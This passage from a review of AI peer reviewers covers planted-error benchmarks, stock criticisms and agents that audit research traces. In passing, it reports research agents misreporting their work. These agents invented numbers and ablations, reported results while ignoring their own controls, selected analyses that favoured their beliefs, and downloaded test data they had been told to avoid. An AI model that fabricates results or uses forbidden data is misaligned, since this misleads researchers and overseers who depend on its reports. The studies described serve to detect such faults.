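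Xu and colleagues also scored the criticisms from 0 to 5 for how closely and specifically they described the planted problem, with 0 for a miss. GPT-4o averaged 1.34 and humans 3.52. Dividing by the success rates gives averages of about 2.6 for GPT-4o and 4.1 for humans when they identified the right type of problem. GPT-4o found fewer of the problems than humans did and described those it found more vaguely. These averages cover all 11 types of problem, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

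The amount of stock criticism seems to vary widely between models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases that would fit almost any machine-learning paper, such as requests for "hyperparameter sensitivity" analysis or more recent comparisons. Depending on the phrase, it appeared in a Llama model's reviews of 18% to 74% of 50 ICLR papers, a Qwen model's reviews of 4% to 48% and a GPT model's reviews of 0% to 16%. No phrase appeared in more than about 7% of 192 human reviews. The hyperparameter request closely resembles the weak proposals in *AblationBench*.

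*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorted the weaknesses named in reviews into 14 themes, including insufficient ablations and hyperparameter analysis. Human and AI reviewers raised several of the same major themes, but AI reviewers complained particularly often about weak baseline comparisons.

AI reviews of different papers also resemble one another more than human reviews do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers were 33% to 36% more similar to one another than human reviews were, and Claude's were 23% to 26% more similar, even when the comparison covered only weaknesses and questions. The difference was much smaller, about a third of a standard deviation, among the more than 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026. A common writing style could explain part of the difference.

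Many papers do lack ablations, so a reviewer that often says so may still be right. A tester could check whether a model's remark depends on the missing ablation by giving it two copies of a paper, one with the crucial ablation and one without. A stock remark would appear in both reviews.

Methods that generate more criticisms can improve recall without solving this problem. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) used separate copies of a model to extract the caveats a paper states, look for unstated weaknesses, act as a peer reviewer and consult related papers. With GPT-4o mini, this raised the share of known limitations covered from 49% to 65%. The paper's main measure doesn't penalise irrelevant criticisms. When a small Llama model revised its criticisms after feedback, the share that matched a known limitation rose from 37% to 45%, but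 the share of known limitations covered fell from 66% to 54%.

### Missing experiments in agents' research

No published study appears to measure how many missing ablations AI reviewers find in research run by agents. This matters because agents' experiments are often incomplete. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined papers by three agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that their greatest weakness was experimental rigour. The agents routinely failed to plan, run and faithfully report experiments.

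A reviewer should find it easier to spot a gap with a list of the experiments that ought to exist. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a paper's method has three components, A, B and C, and its table gives results for six of the eight configurations. The paper's claim is that A is the most critical component. The two missing configurations have B on and A off, and one of them is the full method without A, which is the ablation the claim most needs. The table looks thorough, and A helps in both comparisons it allows, but neither includes B.

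The agent has to identify the missing configurations from 150 experiment logs and judge whether the authors left them out to protect their claim. The instructions mention all eight configurations and ask which are absent, so the agent doesn't have to work out what should be there. The best system solved 68.3% of the benchmark's 82 tasks, but most of those tasks test other research skills.

An agent's own plan can serve as such a list. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer examined five drafts by research agents, and the agents then added conditions that they had planned but left out. The most serious finding concerned controls that one agent had run and then ignored. It was testing whether embeddings (lists of numbers that represent data) improved a model's predictions. Shuffled embeddings and different random seeds changed the results as much as the real embeddings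 did, yet the agent presented the improvement in its abstract without applying a rule it had written before seeing the results. The reviewer made 40 findings across the five drafts, but that count can't be used to calculate a detection rate because it leaves out any missing experiments that the reviewer overlooked.

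## What do code, logs and data add to a review?

An agent's plan and logs can reveal that the agent ran a control and then ignored it, which the finished paper may not mention. Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help an AI reviewer. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2025, check projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for the four pitfalls they had studied in those systems. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the code and logs, and always told it which pitfall to look for and how.

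| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Recall, paper alone | False-positive rate, paper alone | Accuracy, with code and logs | Recall, with code and logs | False-positive rate, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 67.0% | 52.0% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47.0% | 56.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
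| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the model did no better than guessing. Its F1 score was 0.48, lower than the 0.67 from flagging every project in a set where half are faulty. With the code and logs, the F1 score rose to 0.75.

Accuracy on leakage improved most, partly because of how Luo and colleagues built the test. The two agents rarely or never leaked data in the way the test required, so the researchers created the faulty projects by hand. They changed the code so that the training set included the test set and edited the logs to match, but they don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, a reviewer who saw only the paper could have done no better than guessing. The test therefore shows that leakage can be impossible to detect from a paper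 alone, but it doesn't measure how often that is true of agents' papers.

Giving the model the code and logs doubled its recall on cases where an agent had picked its reported result by test score, and hardly changed its false-positive rate. Logs list the candidates that the paper leaves out, so the model could compare them with the reported one. It still missed a third of these cases. Luo and colleagues credit the logs for this gain and the code for the gain on leakage. Their explanation is plausible, but the model always received the code and logs together, so the test can't separate their effects.

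Even with the full record, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in five had the pitfall, about two in five of the model's flags would be right. A newer model would probably do better. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the code and logs with every paper by a research agent.

Papers can also report work that never happened. A reader who has only the text can't tell an ablation the agent ran from one it made up, because an invented table can look just like a real one. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) checked papers by their own research agent against its code and results. The agent had written 18 papers extending three published methods. For one method, the paper Miyai and colleagues judged best got 6 out of 10 from DeepReviewer, an AI reviewer that scores manuscripts. Other papers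 on the same method got 6.25 and 6.5, although they contained more invented numbers and claims.

The score differences are small, and the people who found the inventions had also picked the best paper. Still, the scores did not reveal the inventions. Copying errors are easier to prevent than inventions. Miyai and colleagues had a program turn the ablation results directly into tables for the paper, which they say greatly reduced mistakes in the numbers.

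### Why p-hacking needs the trace

In Gunsilius and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer passed almost every analysis, even though the agent had favoured significant results. Selection happens across all the analyses an agent tried, so each one can pass review on its own.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded every step of this process. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 four questions on which researchers disagree, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. Each agent's prompt stated a belief on one side of the question and told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, but did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. With 20 agents on each side of each question, this produced 160 reports.

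On all four questions, the two sides reached different conclusions from the same data. On immigration, their estimates of the effect differed by 0.020 on average. Human research teams with opposing views had analysed the same survey, and the gap between them was 0.028. Miao and colleagues then removed any real relationship by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, and a gap of 0.008 remained.

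GPT-5.4 found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and it passed the two sides at similar rates. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics judged each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). All the reviewers saw the question, a description of the dataset and a summary of the reported analysis, which is about as much as a typical publication provides. They did not see the other 99 analyses.

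The pass rates are probably somewhat inflated, because another agent had already checked each analysis and fixed its statistics where necessary. The human reviewers also agreed only weakly with each other, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The logs show how the gap arose. In the first round, the two sides' estimates were nearly the same. The gap widened as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose which analysis to report. In one case, two agents with opposing beliefs got similar negative estimates from the same simple kind of model. The anti-immigration agent took its estimate as a sign that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the model "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and set out to adjust for differences between countries. Its concern was legitimate, but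 an agent that looks for confounds only when a result contradicts its belief will reach biased conclusions. A reader who had only the final report would see a careful adjustment without the estimate that prompted it.

The choice of measure had a similar effect. Analyses using the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those using the number arriving tended to give positive ones. Both are reasonable measures of immigration, and the pro-immigration agents used arrivals more often.

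For research that left no trace, Miao and colleagues propose building a substitute. Agents with opposing and neutral views run many analyses of the same data, and an AI reviewer discards those with major errors. The *m*-value then measures how extreme the reported result is among the analyses that remain. If *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from this set and *t*₀ is the reported result, then

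*m* = 2 min{Pr(*T* ≤ *t*₀), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*₀)}.

A p-value depends on how results would vary across datasets under a fixed analysis, while the *m*-value depends on how they vary across analyses of the same data. For the immigration question, agents produced 4,392 analyses that remained after review, at a cost of about $100. Human teams had reported 897 analyses of the same question, and 13.5% of them had an *m*-value below 0.05. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set, about 5% would have.

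Selective reporting would produce such an excess, but so would a difference in which analyses people and agents consider worth trying. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. An unusual analysis may also be the best one. A reviewer can use the *m*-value to identify results that need explaining, but needs a trace to see whether the researcher tried other analyses first.

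### Using an agent to audit the trace

A long project can produce more code and logs than a person can read. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that saves a copy of its work after every step, so that other models, called audit agents, can search the record.

To test the audits, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on a project to classify variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. A model falsified 25 of them, for instance by inflating a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never happened. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of claims. The auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Its F1 score was 0.965 when it had the trace and 0.268 when it had only the report.

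The score without the trace partly reflects the scoring rule, which counted "uncertain" as a failure to detect. An auditor that can't check a claim should often answer "uncertain", so a sensible auditor would score badly. The high score with the trace is better evidence, because the auditor had to flag the false claims without flagging many true ones.

How the record is organised also matters. Auditors did less well on the records of two other systems, Kosmos and a general-purpose coding agent. The coding agent had used the same validation set to choose its model and to evaluate it, a form of data leakage. Its original report included a warning about this, but the falsified version omitted it. All three audits missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

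This test measures whether a report matches the record, not whether the research is sound. If DiscoveryAgent had run a confounded comparison and described it accurately, the correct label for the claim would have been "supported".

Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people. Eight participants each had an hour to find errors in a paper about an earlier DiscoveryAgent project, in which the researchers had planted 36. Four had the paper and code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the trace and an audit agent.

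| | Paper and code, no AI tools | Paper, code, trace and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Queen and colleagues describe the benefit of an audit agent as both "nine times" and "14x". The first figure is the ratio between the shares of findings that matched a planted error, 42.4% with the agent and 4.8% without it. The second is the ratio between the numbers of planted errors found per person, 3.50 and 0.25. Both ratios depend on a single match in the group without the agent. One more match in that group would have cut them to about 4.5 and 7.

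Even with an audit agent, each participant found only about 10% of the planted errors. Some of the findings that matched no planted error may have been real errors made by the research agent that did the original work. The comparison is confounded because one group had both the trace and an AI model's help, while the other had neither. A third group with an AI model, the paper and the code, but no trace, would show how much the trace contributes.

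The audits also found problems in DiscoveryAgent's own research. On a task to predict how mutations affect proteins, an audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of the test data, which the researchers had told DiscoveryAgent to avoid. The audit identified the round in which this happened. Queen and colleagues restored a copy saved at the end of the previous round, blocked the relevant web addresses and resumed the project. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

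In another audit, Queen and colleagues examined DiscoveryAgent's claim that "relay genes", which both receive and exert a lot of regulation, are unusually likely to be suitable drug targets. The confound was that some genes have more detailed database entries than others, which could make them look like better targets. When audit agents repeated the analysis with an adjustment for this difference, the association weakened, and only the part concerning small-molecule drugs held up. The agents needed the data and permission to run new analyses. Checking the report against the logs would not have been enough, because DiscoveryAgent had never considered the confound.

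### Checks by a program and by a model

A simple program can make some of these comparisons. If a report gives the source of every number, the program can check each number against its source. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, compared such programs with a model auditor, GPT-5.6-Terra, in two studies of scientific results and data. A third study tested the model on scientific code. The model read each item several times, and an item counted as flagged if the model found a problem serious enough to block the work in any reading.

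| Material and fault | Method | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results: report, results file and log disagree | Source check | 49 of 49 | 0 of 74 |
| Results: same wrong value throughout | Source check | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 |
| Results: same wrong value throughout | Model | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data: seven types of fault | Fixed rules | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| Data: seven types of fault | Model | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
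| Data: seven types of fault | Either | 112 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Code: auditor told to expect the whole problem | Model | 71 of 81 | 103 of 150 |
| Code: auditor told to expect one step | Model | 59 of 81 | 54 of 150 |

The study of results used 74 correct programs written for SciCode, a benchmark of research coding problems with tests written by scientists. Dong packaged each program with its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report, then made a faulty copy of each package. These records disagreed in 49 copies, for example because the report had the wrong sign. In the other 25, the log, results file and report all contained the same wrong value, either 1,000 times too large or 5% off.

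The source check caught every disagreement and none of the consistent errors, as its design would suggest. The model caught 23 of the 25 consistent errors, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) as 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags were based on wrong calculations. Rerunning the programs also exposed most of the faults in the study, but missed four because the correct values were so close to zero that the changes fell within the comparison's tolerance.

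A confounded result is harder to catch than these consistent errors. For example, rerunning the invented image classifier experiment with the same unequal tuning would produce roughly the same two scores, so neither a source check nor a recalculation would find anything wrong.

Dong read the model's flags on 12 supposedly clean packages and found that 8 identified real mistakes in how the packages were put together, such as a report that misdescribed where the program's inputs came from. The other 4 were wrong. A false-positive rate can therefore partly measure the tester's own errors, just as an incomplete list of known errors can make a correct criticism look false.

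For the data study, Dong took 120-row samples from four tables of physical measurements, each with a description of its columns, and damaged half of the samples. The fixed rules, written from the descriptions, caught duplicated rows, negative values where none should occur, and similar faults. The model did worse than the rules on every fault they covered, but it could interpret what a column meant. For instance, it noticed that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have a mean radius of 1.6 picometres. Dong had converted the mean to a different unit.

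The model flagged none of the 20 samples with duplicated rows, which can cause leakage if copies of a row end up in both the training and test sets. Neither method flagged any of the 20 samples in which Dong had shuffled some of the target values. Each value in such a table looks normal, and only a calculation across many rows could reveal that the shuffled values are no longer related to the rest of their rows.

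In the code study, the auditor saw the task description and the code, but no tests. At first the description covered a whole research problem, although each program had to carry out only one step. The auditor flagged more than two-thirds of the correct programs, sometimes because they didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the description to focus on the single step, flags on correct programs fell by almost half, but recall also fell, from 88% to 73%. Some of the labels are doubtful because an expert review of SciCode found tests that reject correct solutions.

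Reading the same code repeatedly raised both recall and false alarms. With the rewritten description, one reading flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones, and eight readings flagged 73% and 36%. Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. In a separate study of short general-purpose programs, Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for behaviour that the visible tests didn't cover. Recall over eight readings rose from 30% to 61%, and the share of correct programs flagged rose from 16% to 37%.

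### An error that every check passed

In Dong's project, Claude models designed and ran the studies, analysed the results and wrote the reports under Dong's direction. GPT-6-Astra reviewed every report with access to the raw records.

One study tested whether a clearer specification (the description of what a program should do) helps an auditor find a fault. The auditor read the program with the original specification, a clarified one, and a placebo that added text of the same length. An automated check confirmed that the program was the same in all three conditions, so it could not be a confound.

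For 384 readings, however, it was the wrong program. Some problems had more than one generated solution, and the agent's code looked up the program by problem instead of by solution. Every condition showed the same wrong program, so the check for differences passed. The Claude agent eventually noticed that a program on one of its rating sheets returned exactly the answer that the tests had supposedly rejected. No automated check or AI review had caught the mistake, and Dong writes that nobody knows what other mistakes of that kind remain.

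The AI reviews did find other errors, including some that changed results. One review found that a script had misread some of the data, so Dong had to recompute a whole set of comparisons. Once the inputs were correct, the reviewer could reproduce the figures, and most of its remaining objections concerned what the text claimed about them. Dong concludes that the reviews were reliable at recalculating numbers but unreliable at interpreting them. Such reviews are poorly suited to finding confounds, which are errors of interpretation.

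### Turning claims into tests

Writing each claim in a form that a program can test can leave less to interpretation. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) does this with a software library called ARATest. A research agent, or someone working from a published paper, records which cases a claim covers, which quantities it compares and what relation must hold between them. For a claim about all covered cases, ARATest reports a violation if any case fails and reports that the claim holds if every case passes. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

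Whether the data support a claim can depend on which cases the claim covers. One paper claims that, on four named datasets, a measure called LCA distance is a better predictor than ordinary accuracy of how well image classifiers do on unfamiliar images. The paper's table supports this for all four. On a fifth dataset, accuracy is the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.980 compared with 0.582 for LCA distance, but the claim explicitly excludes that dataset. A program that tested every row of the table would therefore wrongly reject the claim.

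By default, ARATest checks claims against the evidence already reported. He et al. planted 553 faults in reported tables, and ARATest caught all of them. A language model given the same evidence caught 342, and one that could also use a calculator caught 319. ARATest raised no false alarms on 19 sound controls, but with so few controls, its false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%.

Most claims don't fit this format. He and colleagues could connect only 54 of the 243 claims in 33 structured records of research to the evidence needed to test them. Of these 54, 32 held, 8 were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Two of the violations came from published papers whose text contradicted their tables, and their authors confirmed both errors. Another four came from mistakes in the structured records, not in the papers. The share of claims that can be connected to evidence could be lower for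 other papers, because He and colleagues designed their templates using these claims.

ARATest can also send an agent to rerun the released code and collect new results. In six such tests on two published papers, four claims held. The other two tests were inconclusive, but they revealed behaviour that the reported evidence could not have shown. The agent may run an experiment that doesn't test the claim properly, so ARATest treats a failure in these tests as a reason to investigate, not a refutation.

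New runs can expose a confound if they change the confounding factor. One of ARATest's templates compares pairs of runs that differ in a single factor and requires the user to list what must stay the same. For the invented image classifier, the user would have to include the number of tuning runs among these. If the recorded claim is only that the new method scores higher than the baseline, an agent could repeat the original experiment with the same unequal tuning, and the claim would pass.

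## How often are AI criticisms right, compared with human ones?

An AI reviewer that reads code and data can find more faults, but it wastes researchers' time if many of its criticisms are wrong. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating AI and human criticisms of papers in their own subfields. All 82 papers had public referee reports and a public copy of the manuscript from before the review, so the AI reviewers could read what the referees had read. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, working as agents that could open supplementary files and any submitted code, run programs and search the web.

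A criticism counted as fully positive if the scientist judged it correct, gave it the highest of three grades for significance and found its evidence sufficient. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
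| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

Between 14% and 18% of the AI criticisms were incorrect, compared with 8% of the best referee's. The AI reviewers made up for this by raising more significant points. GPT-5.2 beat the best referee in fully positive criticisms by a statistically significant margin, while the other two models were about level with that referee.

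The scientists had to reject any criticism that was unclear or that they doubted even slightly, so some of the "incorrect" criticisms were only badly worded. Even so, the AI error rates are well above the 3% to 4% false flag rate that Zubeldia and colleagues reported for their own system, using AI models as judges.

### The effect of a five-item limit

Kim and colleagues allowed each AI reviewer at most five criticisms per paper and told it to put the most significant first. The human referees had no limit and made a median of seven. This favours the AI reviewers on the composite measure. If a referee makes five important points and adds ten small ones, at most a third of the criticisms can be fully positive, even though the small points don't make the important ones less useful.

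The result reverses when we compare the number of fully positive ratings instead of the percentage. The top-rated referees' criticisms received 544, and GPT-5.2's received 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best referee 49% of the time, and each of the other models did so less than a third of the time.

The AI reviewers also had to back up every criticism with quotations, which referees seldom do, so the ratings for evidence partly reflect that instruction. The fixed layout made AI criticisms easy to recognise, so a scientist's opinion of AI could have raised or lowered the ratings.

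Kim and colleagues later automated the test by having an AI judge do the rating. Raising GPT-5.4's limit from 5 criticisms to 15 increased the number it made per paper from 3.6 to 7.4, and the judge still rated about 95% of them fully positive. But the judge seems lenient. It rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, compared with 60% for the scientists.

Newer models did no better overall in the automated test. The test's F1 score combines the share of a model's criticisms that are fully positive with the share of fully positive human criticisms that the model also makes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5%, almost the same as Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 scored 41.4%, below GPT-5.2's 47.4%. GPT-5.4's criticisms were more often fully positive, but it made fewer of them. The study dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

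### What the AI reviewers noticed

About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, close to the 84% for AI criticisms that a human had also made. The three AI reviewers together made only 59% of the fully positive human criticisms, and they repeated one another much more than the referees did. A single AI reviewer made 27% of a referee's criticisms, about the same as the 26% that a second referee made.

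Several AI criticisms that the scientists praised concern faults that research agents also produce. In a paper on a system that predicts which proteins interact, GPT-5.2 found that there was no validation set and that the code used the test set to choose the model and decide when to stop training. Gemini 3.0 Pro found another leak in the code, which added predicted interactions for the test pairs to the network that the model then used to predict those same pairs. The scientist who rated these criticisms confirmed both faults.

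A paper on a wireless health sensor claimed up to 800 readings per second. Gemini found that the code paused for half a second in every cycle, which limits the sensor to about two readings per second. The scientist commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the code.

Other criticisms concerned assumptions of independence. One paper added deaths caused by extreme temperatures to deaths from COVID-19, and treated the two as independent because it had removed COVID-19 deaths before estimating the effect of temperature. All three AI reviewers objected. Gemini pointed out that the pandemic could still have affected the remaining deaths, for example by overloading hospitals. Opus 4.5 also questioned a statistical test based on about a dozen heatwaves. The scientist agreed and added a stronger objection that Opus had missed: observations from different regions during the same heatwave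 are not independent.

A missing control does not always undermine a conclusion. NequIP, a model that predicts the forces between atoms, was trained on 133 structures and was more accurate than DeepMD, an older model trained on 133,500. Gemini called the comparison unfair because the authors had not trained DeepMD on the same 133 structures. The models differ in both method and amount of training data, but having less data puts NequIP at a disadvantage, so the difference in data is unlikely to explain its better accuracy. The missing run matters for the stronger claim that DeepMD needs 1,000 times as much data, because DeepMD might have done equally well with far fewer structures. Gemini also made this narrower criticism, which is the one the authors would need to answer.

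### Where AI criticisms go wrong

The scientists' most common complaint, made in 54 of 260 comments on weaknesses, was that an AI reviewer didn't know what was normal in the subfield. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing the details that an outsider would need to repeat the analysis. The scientist replied that such material stays inside CERN, the laboratory that ran the experiment, and that nobody expects authors to release it. In another 46 comments, scientists objected to demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

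In 37 comments, the scientists noted that the AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Opus 4.5 said a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction in an equation and seven lines of text. Kim and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the agents' limited memory. When an agent has read more than it can hold, it summarises the earlier material and loses details. This matters for confounds because a control may be described only in a supplement. The comments were optional, so these counts don't show how often each mistake occurs.

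Participants in a much larger trial had similar complaints. The AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers in its full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and conference officials. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.49 points higher for suggestions about research design. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points).

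Among reviewers and officials, 47% agreed the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and nobody checked whether the reported technical errors were real.

### Student projects with the code attached

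Journal referees rarely read code, so an AI agent that reads it has an advantage. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 student projects for which every reviewer had the code. The projects came from a graduate time series course at the University of Michigan. In each project, students fitted a model of a hidden process, such as the spread of a disease, to incomplete data, such as reported cases. About five other students reviewed each project, and the instructor evaluated their reviews, added comments and published a combined version.

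Four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the same projects, making at most 15 points each. One had no special instructions, and the other three had a checklist for this kind of analysis. On average, the agents raised 32% to 36% of the issues in the human reviews, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The agents often found code that ran without crashing but calculated the wrong thing. In one disease model, the rate at which people lost their immunity should have depended on the number who had recovered, but the code used the number currently infected. All four agents noticed this error, which the human reviewers had missed.

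Another project compared a disease model that included immigration with one that did not. The agent without a checklist noticed that the students had changed the settings but never rebuilt the model, so the "immigration" runs almost certainly used the original model, which made the comparison meaningless. Lee and colleagues confirmed the mistake by reading the code. The other agents and the human reviewers missed it.

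The checklist changed what the agents looked for. In about 13 of the 16 projects from one semester, an agent with the checklist and course notes complained that the students had not compared their model with a simpler one. The agent without a checklist never raised this. A checklist can therefore prompt an AI reviewer to ask for missing baselines, though a request made in four-fifths of reviews may become a stock remark. Lee and colleagues think the checklist also drew attention away from project-specific bugs, as in the immigration example.

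Humans raised 271 issues that all four agents missed. Of these, 77 were about the interpretation of results and 79 were about the argument, including whether the conclusions followed from the evidence. For example, human reviewers recognised that a flat likelihood curve meant the data could not determine a parameter, not that the fitting procedure had failed. Confounds are more like these missed issues than like the bugs the agents caught.

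A point that no human raised could be a discovery or a mistake, so the overlap figures don't measure how often the agents were right. Lee and colleagues checked selected cases by hand. In one, all four agents correctly objected that a graph did not match its label, but they exaggerated how much this mattered.

### Reviewers that flag almost everything

Like Gemma 3 27B, two other models in Thelwall's test reported "clear errors" in most published articles. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, did so for 58% to 95% of articles, depending on the journal, and DeepSeek R1 for 58% to 86% of the articles on which it gave a usable answer.

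High recall is of little use if a reviewer flags almost every article. If a share *b* of articles have a flaw that invalidates their conclusion and the reviewer flags a share *s* of all articles, at most *b*/*s* of the flagged articles can be invalid. With *b* at 10% and *s* at 97%, even a reviewer that catches every invalid article is right about only 10.3% of the articles it flags, compared with an expected 10% for articles picked at random.

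*SciReview*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, shows how much false positives can change the ranking of AI reviewers. Experts wrote research texts and inserted a few plausible conceptual errors into each. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, the highest recall of the three models tested. When a single false positive disqualified a review, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

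That rule is very strict, because if each of a reviewer's eight flags had an independent 10% chance of being false, only 43% of its reviews (0.9⁸) would contain no false positives. The result also conflicts with Kim and colleagues' automated test, in which 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms were fully positive but only 60% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were. The five-item limit may have kept GPT-5.4 from adding weaker criticisms. The tests also differ in what counts as a bad criticism, since a true but trivial point fails Kim and colleagues' standard but isn't a false positive.

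### How many planted errors do human referees find?

Medical journals have tested human referees by planting errors in papers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who returned a report mentioned an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names or asking the referees to sign their reports made no significant difference.

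*What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 referees for the *BMJ*. Each referee received three papers, each containing nine major errors. On average they found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the total. Short training courses had little effect.

These referees found biased randomisation, a direct source of confounding, more often than any other error. Doctors assign patients to treatments at random so that the groups differ only by chance in everything except the treatment. If the assignment is biased, one group may be healthier from the start, and the result can't be attributed to the treatment. More than 60% of the referees who recommended rejecting a paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection.

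Referees also miss naturally occurring faults. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (2015) cites a study in which they found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

These figures are not directly comparable with AI detection rates of 60% to 80%. A referee advises an editor on whether to publish a paper and may stop after finding enough reasons to reject it. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a referee from a *BMJ* experiment recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted them. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because Schroter and colleagues' referees found fewer errors when they did not recommend rejection. AI reviewers in planted-error tests, by contrast, are often explicitly told to list errors. The human and AI tests also use different errors and subjects.

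Human scores depend on the task as much as AI scores do. People did far better in Xu and colleagues' study, where they knew which aspect of a paper to examine, than in Queen and colleagues' study, where they had to search a whole paper and its code without AI tools.

### AI and human scores on AI-written papers

In October 2025, the Agents4Science conference used AI reviewers on papers written mainly by AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models scored 253 submissions on a scale of 1 to 6. The organisers had adjusted the models' instructions to bring their scores closer to human scores on earlier ICLR papers. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers with an average AI score of at least 4.0, without seeing the AI reviews.

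| AI reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average difference from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The differences don't show which score was higher, but Gemini's is so large that it must come mostly from scoring papers higher than the experts did. If Gemini never scored a paper below the expert, the experts' average was at most 6 − 2.73, or about 3.3, while the AI average for the same papers was at least 4.0. The experts' scores were likely to be somewhat lower anyway, because choosing papers for their high AI scores favours those that the AI reviewers happened to overrate. No human scored the other 174 papers, so we don't know how many good ones the AI reviewers rejected.

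*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models on papers submitted to the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences, and also found that scoring generosity varied by model family. Gemini, Qwen and Llama models scored papers higher than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 scored them lower. Most of the models criticized reproducibility more often than humans did, much as GPT-5.2 did with the particle physics paper.

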